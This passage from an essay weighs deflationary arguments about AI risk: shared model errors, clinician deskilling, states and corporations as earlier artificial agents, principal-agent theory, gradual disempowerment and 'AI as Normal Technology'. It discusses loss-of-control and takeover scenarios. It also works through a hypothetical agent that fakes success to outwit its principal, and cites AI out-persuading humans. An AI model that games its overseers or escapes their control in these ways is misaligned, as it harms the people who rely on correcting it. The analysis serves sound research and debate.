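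Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people taking the same test would cluster on them too. Wenger and Kenett, whose work Kim and colleagues cite, compared models with people directly. On creative tasks, they found that different language models' responses resembled one another much more than different people's responses did. This supports the worry about uniformity, although creative writing is quite different from medical diagnosis.

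Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its own ranking. If firms ranked people at random, an applicant's chance of being rejected by every firm would fall quickly as the number of firms grew, to about 0.3 per cent with 20 firms. When each firm instead picked a language model at random to do the ranking, around 20 per cent of applicants still got no interview from any of the 20. Some of them may have been weak candidates whom human recruiters would also have rejected. But people have always been able to respond to an unfair rejection by applying elsewhere, and an applicant whom the models misjudge cannot escape the error that way. The paper also cites a more hopeful argument, that shared rankings can leave applicants better off on average because those who receive offers have more to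 choose from.

The models in this study are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But accuracy and similarity rose together in the study, so greater accuracy is no reason to expect less similarity.

### Losing the skill to check

Automation can weaken the human oversight that defenders of the argument from human error may cite as a safeguard, in which a person remains in charge and catches what the machine misses. Lewis-Kraus describes how this can happen in aviation. Poor pilots crash planes, so airlines rely more on automation. That allows them to use pilots with less skill or training, who cannot recover the aircraft when the automation fails. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as clinicians' loss of existing abilities because automation reduces their independent practice. Two of the mechanisms it names are automation bias,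 the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to a tool.

The most widely discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without this software at four Polish centres in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

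*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unassisted examinations afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) was about a fifth of the original rate, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of it. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way, and calls the result an early signal.

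A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result, finding neither lasting harm nor lasting improvement. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before AI software was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal, which was not significantly different from the initial rate.

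The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations when their unassisted performance fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the tool is gone. Their experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. The trial was also small, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so a modest loss of skill could have gone undetected.

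If the loss is temporary, a hospital can recover from it after giving up the software. That does not help a doctor whose software fails on an ordinary working day, and the Polish study measured something closer to that situation.

A well-known handover of this kind occurred in 2009, when the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew put a flyable aircraft into a stall and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators later called for more training in flying by hand at high altitude. A single accident cannot show how much skill pilots have lost to automation. Airline travel also became far safer while cockpits were being automated, so the loop Lewis-Kraus describes need not make flying more dangerous on average.

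Software can improve doctors' average performance while making them worse at working without it. Suppose doctors once found adenomas in 28 per cent of examinations, and now find them in 34 per cent with the software and 22 per cent without it. Patients are better off overall as long as the software works more than half the time. When it fails for one doctor, colleagues can step in. But if a faulty update disables it in every hospital on the same morning, all the patients that day get doctors who perform worse than their predecessors did, and no colleague has working software to help.

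### Who answers for the error, and who repairs it

A driver who causes a crash may lose a licence, pay compensation or go to prison. These penalties can't deter a car, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies. With Waymo, responsibility is fairly clear because the company both develops the system and operates the fleet, and injured people already make insurance claims over its crashes. A company can be as opaque as a machine, as Runciman stresses, but a court can reach its money and its directors.

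Responsibility is harder to assign in hospitals, where one firm develops the diagnostic system, a hospital buys it and a doctor signs the report. If the doctor is solely responsible, she answers for mistakes that the software made harder to notice, and using it may also have weakened her ability to spot them. Making the manufacturer solely responsible would give her less reason to check. The argument from human error does not help to divide the blame, because it concerns how many mistakes occur, not who should have prevented a particular one. A surgeon with an excellent record is still responsible for leaving a swab inside a patient. Lewis-Kraus warns that talk of human failings can become an "alibi" for giving machines unwarranted authority.

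Holding anyone responsible also requires records. The IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and classify crashes by hand, a method they consider unsustainable as driverless fleets grow. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the current data collection system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

Defenders of the machines have a good reply to the problem of shared errors: engineers can fix them everywhere at once. When a human driver learns from a near miss, only that driver improves, and no authority can recall other drivers to correct the same mistake. A software correction can improve every car in a fleet, including cars added later. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 after minor collisions, according to a Reuters report that *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites.

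This reply is weaker the longer the fault goes unnoticed. If 100,000 patients with cancer passed through pairs of clinics like the two in the example each month, independent doctors would miss 250 of them twice, and the shared system would miss 3,000 twice. If engineers find the fault after three months and repair it completely, the system will by then have missed 8,250 more patients than the doctors would have. From then on it will miss 250 fewer a month than the doctors would, so it will take another 33 months to make up the loss. If the fault stays hidden for a year, making up the loss will take eleven years.

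Collisions come to light quickly because they leave a damaged car and usually involve another party. A missed cancer may take years to appear, and checking again with the same system will not reveal it sooner. Finding it early requires a check that does not share the system's fault, such as regular readings by doctors working without the software. Even that may need some care to arrange, since the Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas in the examinations they continued to do unaided.

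## States and corporations as earlier artificial agents

The comparisons so far have been to a tool, such as the camera, or a worker, such as a driver or a doctor. They do not address the fear that people will build something powerful that pursues its own ends and that nobody can stop. According to another kind of deflationary argument, which does address this fear, people have lived for centuries with powerful artificial agents, namely states and companies, so the alignment problem is largely a familiar political problem.

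### Hobbes's artificial man

The idea of the state as an artificial agent is much older than the computer. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by asking why automata, "Engines that move themselves by springs and wheeles", should not count as having artificial life, since the heart is only a spring and the joints are only wheels. He went on to say that people had imitated even man by making the state, "an Artificiall Man; though of greater stature and strength than the Naturall", for their own protection. Hobbes was writing just after the English Civil War and the Thirty Years War, and he thought life without such a protector was far more dangerous than life under one.

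*The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) takes the passage seriously but not literally. The historian George Dyson saw in Hobbes's state a kind of distributed brain, but Runciman points out that Hobbes never credits it with intelligence. Like a watch, it coordinates its parts to produce movement. Hobbes thought that groups tended to be stupider than their members. He knew that a monarch might be a fool, but he preferred monarchy because even a fool's rule was better than endless, violent disagreement about who should be in charge. Runciman concludes that the state surpasses people in the scale of its actions, not in the quality of its thinking: "Its superpower is superagency." The comparison with AI is therefore limited, because the state is a precedent for living under something far stronger than any person but not cleverer.

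Runciman's other artificial agent is the modern corporation. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* compares the state to a general AI, because it serves many functions, and the corporation to a narrow AI, because it pursues particular purposes that the state leaves to others. Each also matches a common fear about machines. People depend on the state too heavily to switch it off, and corporations can multiply until nobody can regulate them.

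Runciman thinks modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with powerful forerunners such as Rome and the Catholic Church, because people can reproduce the modern institutions almost anywhere. Denmark and South Korea, for example, both prosper with similar institutions despite having little else in common. As these institutions spread over the past two centuries, economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this transformation the First Singularity, after the futurists' term for a coming moment when machine intelligence transforms human life. Any transformation brought about by AI would then be the second.

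The record of the first is mixed, and Runciman lists world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage alongside the gains. In a hostile review, *David Runciman’s armchair politics*, Eagleton (2023) asks who is included in the "we" who handed over control. He doubts that it includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism or the Native Americans whom European settlers massacred. On his account the state served a particular class, and the process was "Not a handover, but a smash-and-grab". Anyone who cites the age of states and corporations as evidence that people coped therefore has to say which people. Eagleton also complains that Runciman never defines "artificial" and seems to mean little more than "collective" by it. If that is all it means, states and AI systems may have in common only that they are not individual people.

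### Markets, bureaucracies and chatbots

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the Singularity had happened during the long nineteenth century and was over by the end of 1918. He called this a "semi-crank pet notion". That period brought rapid and unpredictable technical change. It also produced the market system and modern bureaucracy, which process information on a vast scale, keep expanding, and treat people, including those who staff them, "like straw dogs".

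In June 2023, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell applied the idea to chatbots in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, published in The Economist. The title refers to an internet joke that depicts a language model as a shoggoth hiding behind a human mask. In H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, shoggoths are shapeless servants that rebelled against their makers. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have "lived among shoggoths for centuries". *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces the passage.

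Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, compares language models to markets, bureaucracies and opinion polls, all of which condense information. A company that makes car batteries does not need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what lithium costs, because the price condenses what miners, shippers and rival buyers know. Bureaucracies sort people and places into categories that officials can count and tax, and opinion polls give politicians a rough picture of what the public wants. These methods all allow millions of strangers to coordinate, but they lose detail. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing into statistical patterns that people can use, and it loses or garbles some of the content.

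Farrell concludes, "When you understand this properly, you stop worrying about the Singularity." He expects AI to change markets and bureaucracies, and perhaps replace some of them, but not to rise up against anyone. But he also regards these older systems as monstrous to anyone who loses a job to economic change or falls into the wrong official category. The economic historian Brad DeLong calls the same systems "slow-AI" in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025).

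Runciman and Farrell use the comparison in nearly opposite ways. Runciman thinks that states really do act, so the world already has long experience of artificial agents. That would make the alignment problem both real and old. Farrell thinks that neither markets nor language models can make choices of their own, and that people who treat either as an intelligent agent are making the same mistake. If he is right, much of the alignment problem rests on a misunderstanding of what the machines are.

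In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) set out the second position in full. They argue that an intelligent agent perceives a changing world, revises its picture of that world and devises new goals, and that large models do none of this. Instead, the models reorganise what people have already written, so someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers. Print, an earlier technology of this type, helped to bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and the researchers think that seeing AI in the same way "increases rather than decreases" its potential impact.

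They allow that an artificial system could in principle acquire an agent's abilities, but in March 2025 they judged all existing systems to be very far from it. Much of the reassurance depends on this judgement, which the growing use of AI agents tests. In *AI as social technology*, a later essay restating their view, Farrell and Shalizi report that a senior Pentagon official wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. They still consider it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. A system that carries out a long task may have no goals of its own, but the comparison with a library catalogue fits it less well.

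Two science-fiction writers compared AI to companies in 2017. Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "slow AIs", machines that optimise for growth above any moral consideration, and that technology billionaires project their fear of their own businesses onto computers (Boing Boing, 2017). In a BuzzFeed essay titled "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism", Ted Chiang suggested that Bill Gates and Elon Musk assume a superintelligent computer would stop at nothing because that is how they had run their own companies.

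### What carries over from the older agents

Like AI, states and companies are large and impersonal. They also have at least three features that people fear in AI, and each feature has prompted its own remedies.

| Shared feature | In a state or company | Feared in AI | Older remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that no member holds | A firm pollutes although its staff dislike pollution | A system pursues a target in ways its designers would reject | Liability, taxes on the harm |
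| Opacity | Nobody can say how a decision came about | Engineers cannot explain an output | Records, audits, rights of appeal |
| Power beyond any individual | One citizen cannot resist an official order | Nobody can switch the system off | Elections, divided powers, competition |

Facebook illustrates the first feature. Its employees know that people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on it. With pollution, a government can supply the missing incentive by taxing carbon, so that the price includes the harm.

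Opacity is familiar from human organizations, whose decisions can puzzle even the people who took part in them. In a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, Runciman gave the example of OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Even Microsoft, one of the company's largest investors, had only a minute's notice. Runciman attributed the difficulty of understanding the dismissal to OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a board of six could remove the chief executive without regard to shareholders (Lewis and Runciman, in *Lewis-Runciman transcript*).

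States and corporations have also restrained one another. When Mark Zuckerberg planned a private currency called Libra, the US Treasury stopped it. Even the largest companies remain subject to states, which have kept armies and currencies to themselves. Runciman uses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's phrase "narrow corridor" to describe the balance in which neither the state nor private power dominates and citizens keep some control. By analogy, rival AI developers might expose one another's failures while governments supervise them all.

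Farrell and colleagues list libel law, peer review, election law, deposit insurance and the American financial regulator among the institutions that tempered earlier technologies, and stress that each took sustained effort and constant revision. These efforts often succeeded only in part. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with bad until the blend just qualified for a better grade, at the farmers' expense. The farmers suspected theft but found it hard to organise against rules that looked merely technical.

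A remedy that works for an organisation may also fail for a machine. Farrell points out that someone can, in principle, follow the paper trail of an official decision and work out why the official made it. A language model leaves no comparable trail, since its answer depends on billions of numerical values that nobody knows how to interpret fully. Auditors can still test what the system does in a range of cases, but testing gives less assurance about cases they did not try.

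### Where the comparison breaks down

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018). Despite his mocking tone, he accepts part of the comparison. He treats companies and future superintelligences as two kinds of non-human optimiser, and evolution, which selects for reproduction, as a third. But he rejects the inference that fears of AI are therefore absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he says, and nobody concludes that such plants will never exist. If companies and AI really do work in similar ways, that makes it more plausible, if anything, that a machine could go wrong as companies do.

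He also finds the charge of projection unconvincing. The worry about superintelligence came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up. The faults of the people who hold a belief also don't show whether it is true. Film stars campaign against global warming, for example, but sexual harassment in Hollywood is not evidence about whether the climate is warming.

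Several of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang had been writing about capitalism and had not tried to prove AI safe. One added that Chiang's essay could count against the danger of AI only if capitalism were harmless, and he believed the opposite. Likewise, in every version of the argument, the likeness between AI and a corporation is reassuring only to the extent that people have managed corporations well.

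Alexander's reply leaves open whether the remedies carry over. That depends on how organisations differ from machines, and the most important difference is that organisations consist of people. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi notes that markets and states do not merely consume the products of human intelligence but "actually run on human beings". A commenter on the Language Log post saw this as a problem for the reassuring reading, because any human institution would end if humanity did, while the people most alarmed about AI fear a machine that could carry on without humans.

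The people inside an organisation can also refuse, leak or quit. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a computer warning of American missiles to be false and declined to report an attack. Companies find it hard to keep a large conspiracy secret, because every participant has a conscience and a career to consider, and some may hold grudges. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The power to quit does not always favour caution, though, since part of that board's job was to put safety before profit. People also refuse less often than one might hope, and most soldiers in the world wars obeyed.

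Leaders may welcome AI partly because it would remove this check. *AI as social technology* quotes Dean Ball, a drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who foresees a chief executive saying "jump" and millions of agents asking "how high?" Farrell and Shalizi doubt that it will work so smoothly. Besides carrying out orders, officials weigh goals that have no common measure, such as immediate relief for the unemployed against a stimulus to the wider economy. A machine cannot optimise such a trade-off until somebody has decided how much weight to give each goal. If senior officials rely on a language model's reports, their subordinates will also try to influence what the model reads.

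Human subordinates resist orders, but they also distort information. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A machine that reported accurately might have prevented some of those deaths. Perfect information and perfect obedience could lead to less harm overall or more, depending on the leaders.

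Speed is another difference. A company can divide its work among thousands of employees, but each thinks at human speed, and they need time to agree. The courts and regulators that oversee the company work at the same speed, which is one reason they can keep up. An AI system can already draft in seconds what takes a person an afternoon. If companies act through such systems while oversight still depends on hearings and appeals, oversight may fall behind even though the law is sound.

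Organisations also cannot copy themselves the way software can. In Runciman's history, only a blueprint spread from country to country. A company that opens a hundred branches has to recruit and train staff for each one, and it cannot copy its best engineer. The owner of an AI system can run as many copies as the hardware allows, each with the full skills of the original. The copies may also lack the conflicting interests that lead employees to expose wrongdoing.

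Some of these differences matter more than others today. Software already works fast and copies easily, but it still depends on people to build its chips, supply its electricity and pay for both. As long as it does, its owners can shut it down, much as a bank can close a company by withdrawing its credit.

### Agents cleverer than their principals

Economists have a formal theory of delegation, in which a principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a manager, whose interests differ. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable proxies for what people want, until people can no longer correct them. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this amounts to predicting extreme agency failure, and that the large literature on agency does not show such failures becoming catastrophic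 when agents are smarter than their principals.

A textbook case helps explain his confidence. An owner can see whether a project succeeds but not whether its manager works hard. Hard work costs the manager the equivalent of $100 and raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent. A bonus *B*, paid only for success, makes the effort worthwhile if 0.8*B* − 100 is at least 0.4*B*, so *B* must be at least $250. With a $250 bonus, the manager expects to receive $200 for $100 worth of effort, and economists call the $100 surplus an agency rent. The calculation does not depend on the manager's intelligence, and the owner's loss is limited because an owner who finds the bonus too expensive can decline to hire anyone.

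Now suppose a cleverer manager discovers how to make a neglected project look successful 70 per cent of the time. The owner would have to offer a bonus of $1,000 to induce hard work, but will do so only after learning of the trick. Until then the bonus stays at $250, and the manager does better by idling, which brings in an expected $175, than by working, which leaves $100 after the cost of effort. If the manager could fake success 80 per cent of the time, no bonus would induce hard work.

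Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020). They found that the literature neither supported nor contradicted Christiano's scenario. Its models seldom feature a principal who is much less capable than the agent or unaware of what the agent might do. The models usually assume that someone will enforce the contract, and their results often change when their assumptions do.

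Patients hire surgeons and small investors own shares in companies that they could never run, which gives Hanson's argument some support. But these people also rely on the judgement of others. Other surgeons can recognise malpractice, for example, and courts can punish it. Hiring experts is therefore a good precedent for AI only if some independent party, human or machine, can understand what the system is doing.

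### An alliance of old and new agents

Runciman thinks that people never fully brought the old agents under control, and he does not use his history to reassure anyone. He regards the drives of states and companies as already in conflict with the planet's needs. He listed for Lewis the four dangers that most concern people who study existential risk: killer robots, climate change, engineered disease and nuclear war. All four are in the hands of states and corporations. If robots do kill everyone, he said, it will be because "we lost control of the political and economic machines that organize our world".

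Runciman fears that states and corporations will join forces with AI and leave people out. Nuclear deterrence shows how this could happen without anyone wanting it. He compares a confrontation over Taiwan to a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to believe it will not swerve. A government can make its threat more credible by taking people out of the decision to launch, because a machine will have no qualms. Each government then has a reason to remove the kind of person who prevented disaster in 1983, and can do so without a superintelligent computer.

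One of his few prescriptions is to let machines give answers but not make decisions. The distinction may be hard to maintain. If a warning system reports that missiles will land in six minutes and recommends a response, the president formally decides but has little chance to do anything but agree.

According to Smith, Runciman's argument implies that people will have to repair their relationship with states and corporations before they can rely on them to control AI. These older agents are the best means available of restraining AI, but both are now using it in ways that undermine freedom. There is some reason to think they can change while people still staff them. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* observes that companies once pursued more than profit, and that the people who run states remain open to persuasion, at least in theory. The political theorist Lea Ypi also reminded Runciman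 that collective life can take forms other than present institutions.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no machine rebels and no dictator plots to take power. People influence institutions openly by voting, buying and suing, but institutions also serve people because they need human labour, taxes and consent. If AI supplies what people used to supply, institutions will no longer have that need, and voting, buying and suing may become less effective too.

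Companies depend on people both as workers and as customers. Wages give people money to spend, and their spending steers production towards food, housing and other things they want. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human staff will lose business to one that does not. Income then shifts from wages to the owners of capital, and production shifts towards what those owners spend it on. Managers who let AI choose suppliers and investments will also understand less about where the company is going. Output might grow quickly throughout, so the usual economic statistics would not show the problem.

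Culture has depended on people even more completely, because ideas could survive only by passing from person to person. A custom that ruined everyone who adopted it would tend to die out with them. AI systems can now write, select and recommend material, and they serve as companions for some users. Kulveit and colleagues worry that ideas will increasingly spread because they suit these systems or hold people's attention, whether or not they benefit people. Culture could also change too fast for societies to notice when a fashion is harmful.

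The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them power that does not depend on elections. A general strike can paralyse a country, and a ruler may fall when troops refuse to fire. A government that drew its revenue from automated companies and used machines for administration and policing would have less reason to bargain with its people. Countries that live on oil are a partial comparison. Political scientists have often linked oil revenue to weak accountability, although Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

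When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it faster in others. Companies that no longer need workers can pay for lobbying and persuasive media, while a government that tries to protect human jobs may see investment move abroad. Each step might look sensible to whoever takes it. Unlike a sudden loss of control, this process can happen slowly. Even so, institutions would become different in kind from earlier ones, because they and people would no longer have the mutual dependence that made earlier institutions tolerable.

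The historical premise can be challenged. Plantation owners depended entirely on slave labour, but enslaved people got neither rights nor wages from this. The colonial subjects in Eagleton's objection also worked and paid taxes. Being needed protects people only when they can withhold what others need, so the argument is better understood as being about bargaining power. Pensioners, by contrast, do little paid work and would make poor soldiers, but democracies treat many of them generously, which suggests that votes and social norms can protect people whom the economy does not need. A defender can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no society has yet tried to support nearly everyone in this way.

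Ownership might replace labour as a source of influence. If citizens held shares in automated companies, directly or through a public fund, they could keep their income and some say over production. But shares have value only if courts and governments enforce their owners' rights, so this solution relies on a state that still answers to its citizens.

Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them of the danger and help them resist it. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with incentives that good advice does not remove. Every company might have an obedient AI that correctly advised it to automate before its competitors did, and together the companies could produce a result that none of their owners wanted. The owners could avoid this only by acting together, through an agreement or a law. Better advice might help them do so, and institutions may adopt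 AI slowly enough to give them time.

The part of the argument about the state may exaggerate how well a government could manage without its citizens' cooperation. *AI as social technology* reports that authoritarian governments hoping to predict unrest with AI face a problem, because suppressing open dissent destroys the data from which a system could learn what dissent looks like. A ruler who no longer needs people's labour may therefore still need them to speak freely, though only a ruler who recognises the problem would have a reason to let them.

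Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people retain and strengthening their control over institutions while they still have it. Timing matters because strikes, boycotts and mass resignations work by withdrawing something an institution needs. Workers who want a legal right to a share of automated production can threaten to stop work today, but once machines have replaced them, they would have to win that right without the threat.

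## AI as a normal general-purpose technology

How long workers keep that threat depends on how quickly AI takes over their work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect this to take decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which are general-purpose technologies, or ones that spread across most of the economy. They think AI could eventually automate most mental work, much as machines took over most physical work after the Industrial Revolution. Their argument is deflationary because it treats this transformation as a familiar kind, and it relies mainly on the claim that AI will spread at a pace similar to that of earlier general-purpose technologies.

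### Three senses of "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe present AI as a tool under human control. They predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, while its effects on the economy and society unfold over decades. They also argue that people should keep AI as a tool, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

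Someone can accept one of these claims without the others, for example by agreeing that today's chatbots are tools but doubting that their successors will be. The prescription also makes the prediction harder to test, because Narayanan and Kapoor believe the outcome depends on what institutions choose to do. If governments gave autonomous systems control of their weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the governments had not followed their advice.

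The word "normal" has caused much confusion. The legal review site Jotwell calls the label's likely effect "constructive misinterpretation." A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, objects that the word does not suit a view on which AI may eventually substitute for people in much of what they do. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the thesis in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology. They conceded in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

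Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that normal technologies are unpredictable. Few people foresaw how many users would treat chatbots as companions, or that flattering chatbots might encourage delusions. The election manipulation that many predicted did not appear. Narayanan and Kapoor present their account as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They do not claim that progress will end there. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict computers would have been futile.

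### From invention to diffusion

The term "AI progress" often lumps together several processes. Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for the development of new methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law. Narayanan's slide presentation for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the sequence with programming. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the innovation. A few people then begin to make simple apps for themselves, and society may eventually adapt to software that everyone tailors to their own needs.

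A company can release a better model overnight, but the model can't help or harm a hospital until someone there uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about the speed of invention than about how people use the models afterwards. They see many opportunities to intervene at that later stage.

Where mistakes are dangerous, safety limits the speed of adoption. The two had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The essay illustrates the reason for caution with a tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, that was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals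 it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

The sepsis tool considered whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records this was an excellent sign of sepsis, because doctors had prescribed the drugs to treat it. On a ward, however, a warning is useful only before anyone has made the diagnosis, when there is no prescription to detect. The tool's test results therefore partly reflected the doctors' own conclusions. Such faults are hard to find in complex models, and regulators add further checks. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite driverless cars. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took over two decades because developers had to establish that each stage was safe before attempting a larger one.

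For ordinary businesses the obstacle is more often organisation, and the standard example is the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers moved between 1880 and 1930 to electric motors that drove individual machines. Saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same labour and capital. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This changed little. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building and managers who had learned to run such a factory.

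DeLong writes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that the economic historian Paul David found that this reorganisation took nearly half a century from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s. David (1990) himself compared the dynamo with the computer. He cites an estimate that, about two decades after the first microprocessor, only 10 per cent of the world's 50 million businesses used computers. Even so, computers had spread faster than the dynamo had at a comparable stage.

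A factory owner with working shafts had good reason to wait until they wore out before installing electric motors, but a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without replacing any equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers can now give users new capabilities almost at once. But they argue that reorganisation was always the slow part, and that it can take a very long time even when the benefits are obvious. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the mid-twentieth century.

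AI systems may also be able to learn only as fast as the organisations that use them operate. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that systems can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to do so by performing real tasks inside organisations. A system learning to close annual accounts, for example, gets one attempt a year at each company. Cotra asked whether skills learned where data are plentiful might carry over to areas where they are scarce, which would remove much of the delay.

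Past technologies also differed in how long they raised productivity growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, point out that the light bulb did so only until the market was saturated. The dynamo and the microscope had longer effects, the dynamo because it prompted further inventions across industry and the microscope because it improved research itself. They consider generative AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question. If generative AI resembles the microscope, its slow spread through ordinary firms may matter less.

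### Why they expect no threshold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody will be able to identify the moment AGI arrives and that no sudden change will follow. Many people expect it to arrive as nuclear weapons did. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics at once.

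In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the conditions it works under as well as its abilities. A model cannot replace a medical researcher if nobody allows it to run experiments on patients, no matter how much medical knowledge it has. A definition based on test scores avoids this problem, but a system may pass the tests and still be of little use at work.

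Narayanan and Kapoor base their doubts about superintelligence on a distinction between capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power, the ability to change the environment. An AI system's power depends on what people connect it to and permit it to do. They also deny that intelligence is defined well enough to rank species and machines on one scale, and they attribute much of human ability to tools rather than biology. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

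On this view, no level of capability makes human control impossible. Operators can audit a system before they use it, monitor it in use, and apply the security principle of "least privilege" by giving it only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor think that businesses already have strong commercial reasons to supervise AI and that regulation can add to them.

Capability is different from power, but it can help a system gain power. A persuasive system may obtain permissions that a less persuasive one would not, and a system that is good at breaking into computers can gain access without permission. The argument therefore depends on some limit to what capability can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed such a limit for persuasion, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They made the same prediction about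 forecasting events such as elections. They thought that much of the error in both tasks is unavoidable and that skilled people are already close to the limit.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, have since found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money to charity is not clearly against the giver's interests, so the prediction may still hold as stated. But the belief behind it, that the best human persuaders are near the limit, now looks doubtful for at least some kinds of persuasion.

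### The case for "profoundly abnormal"

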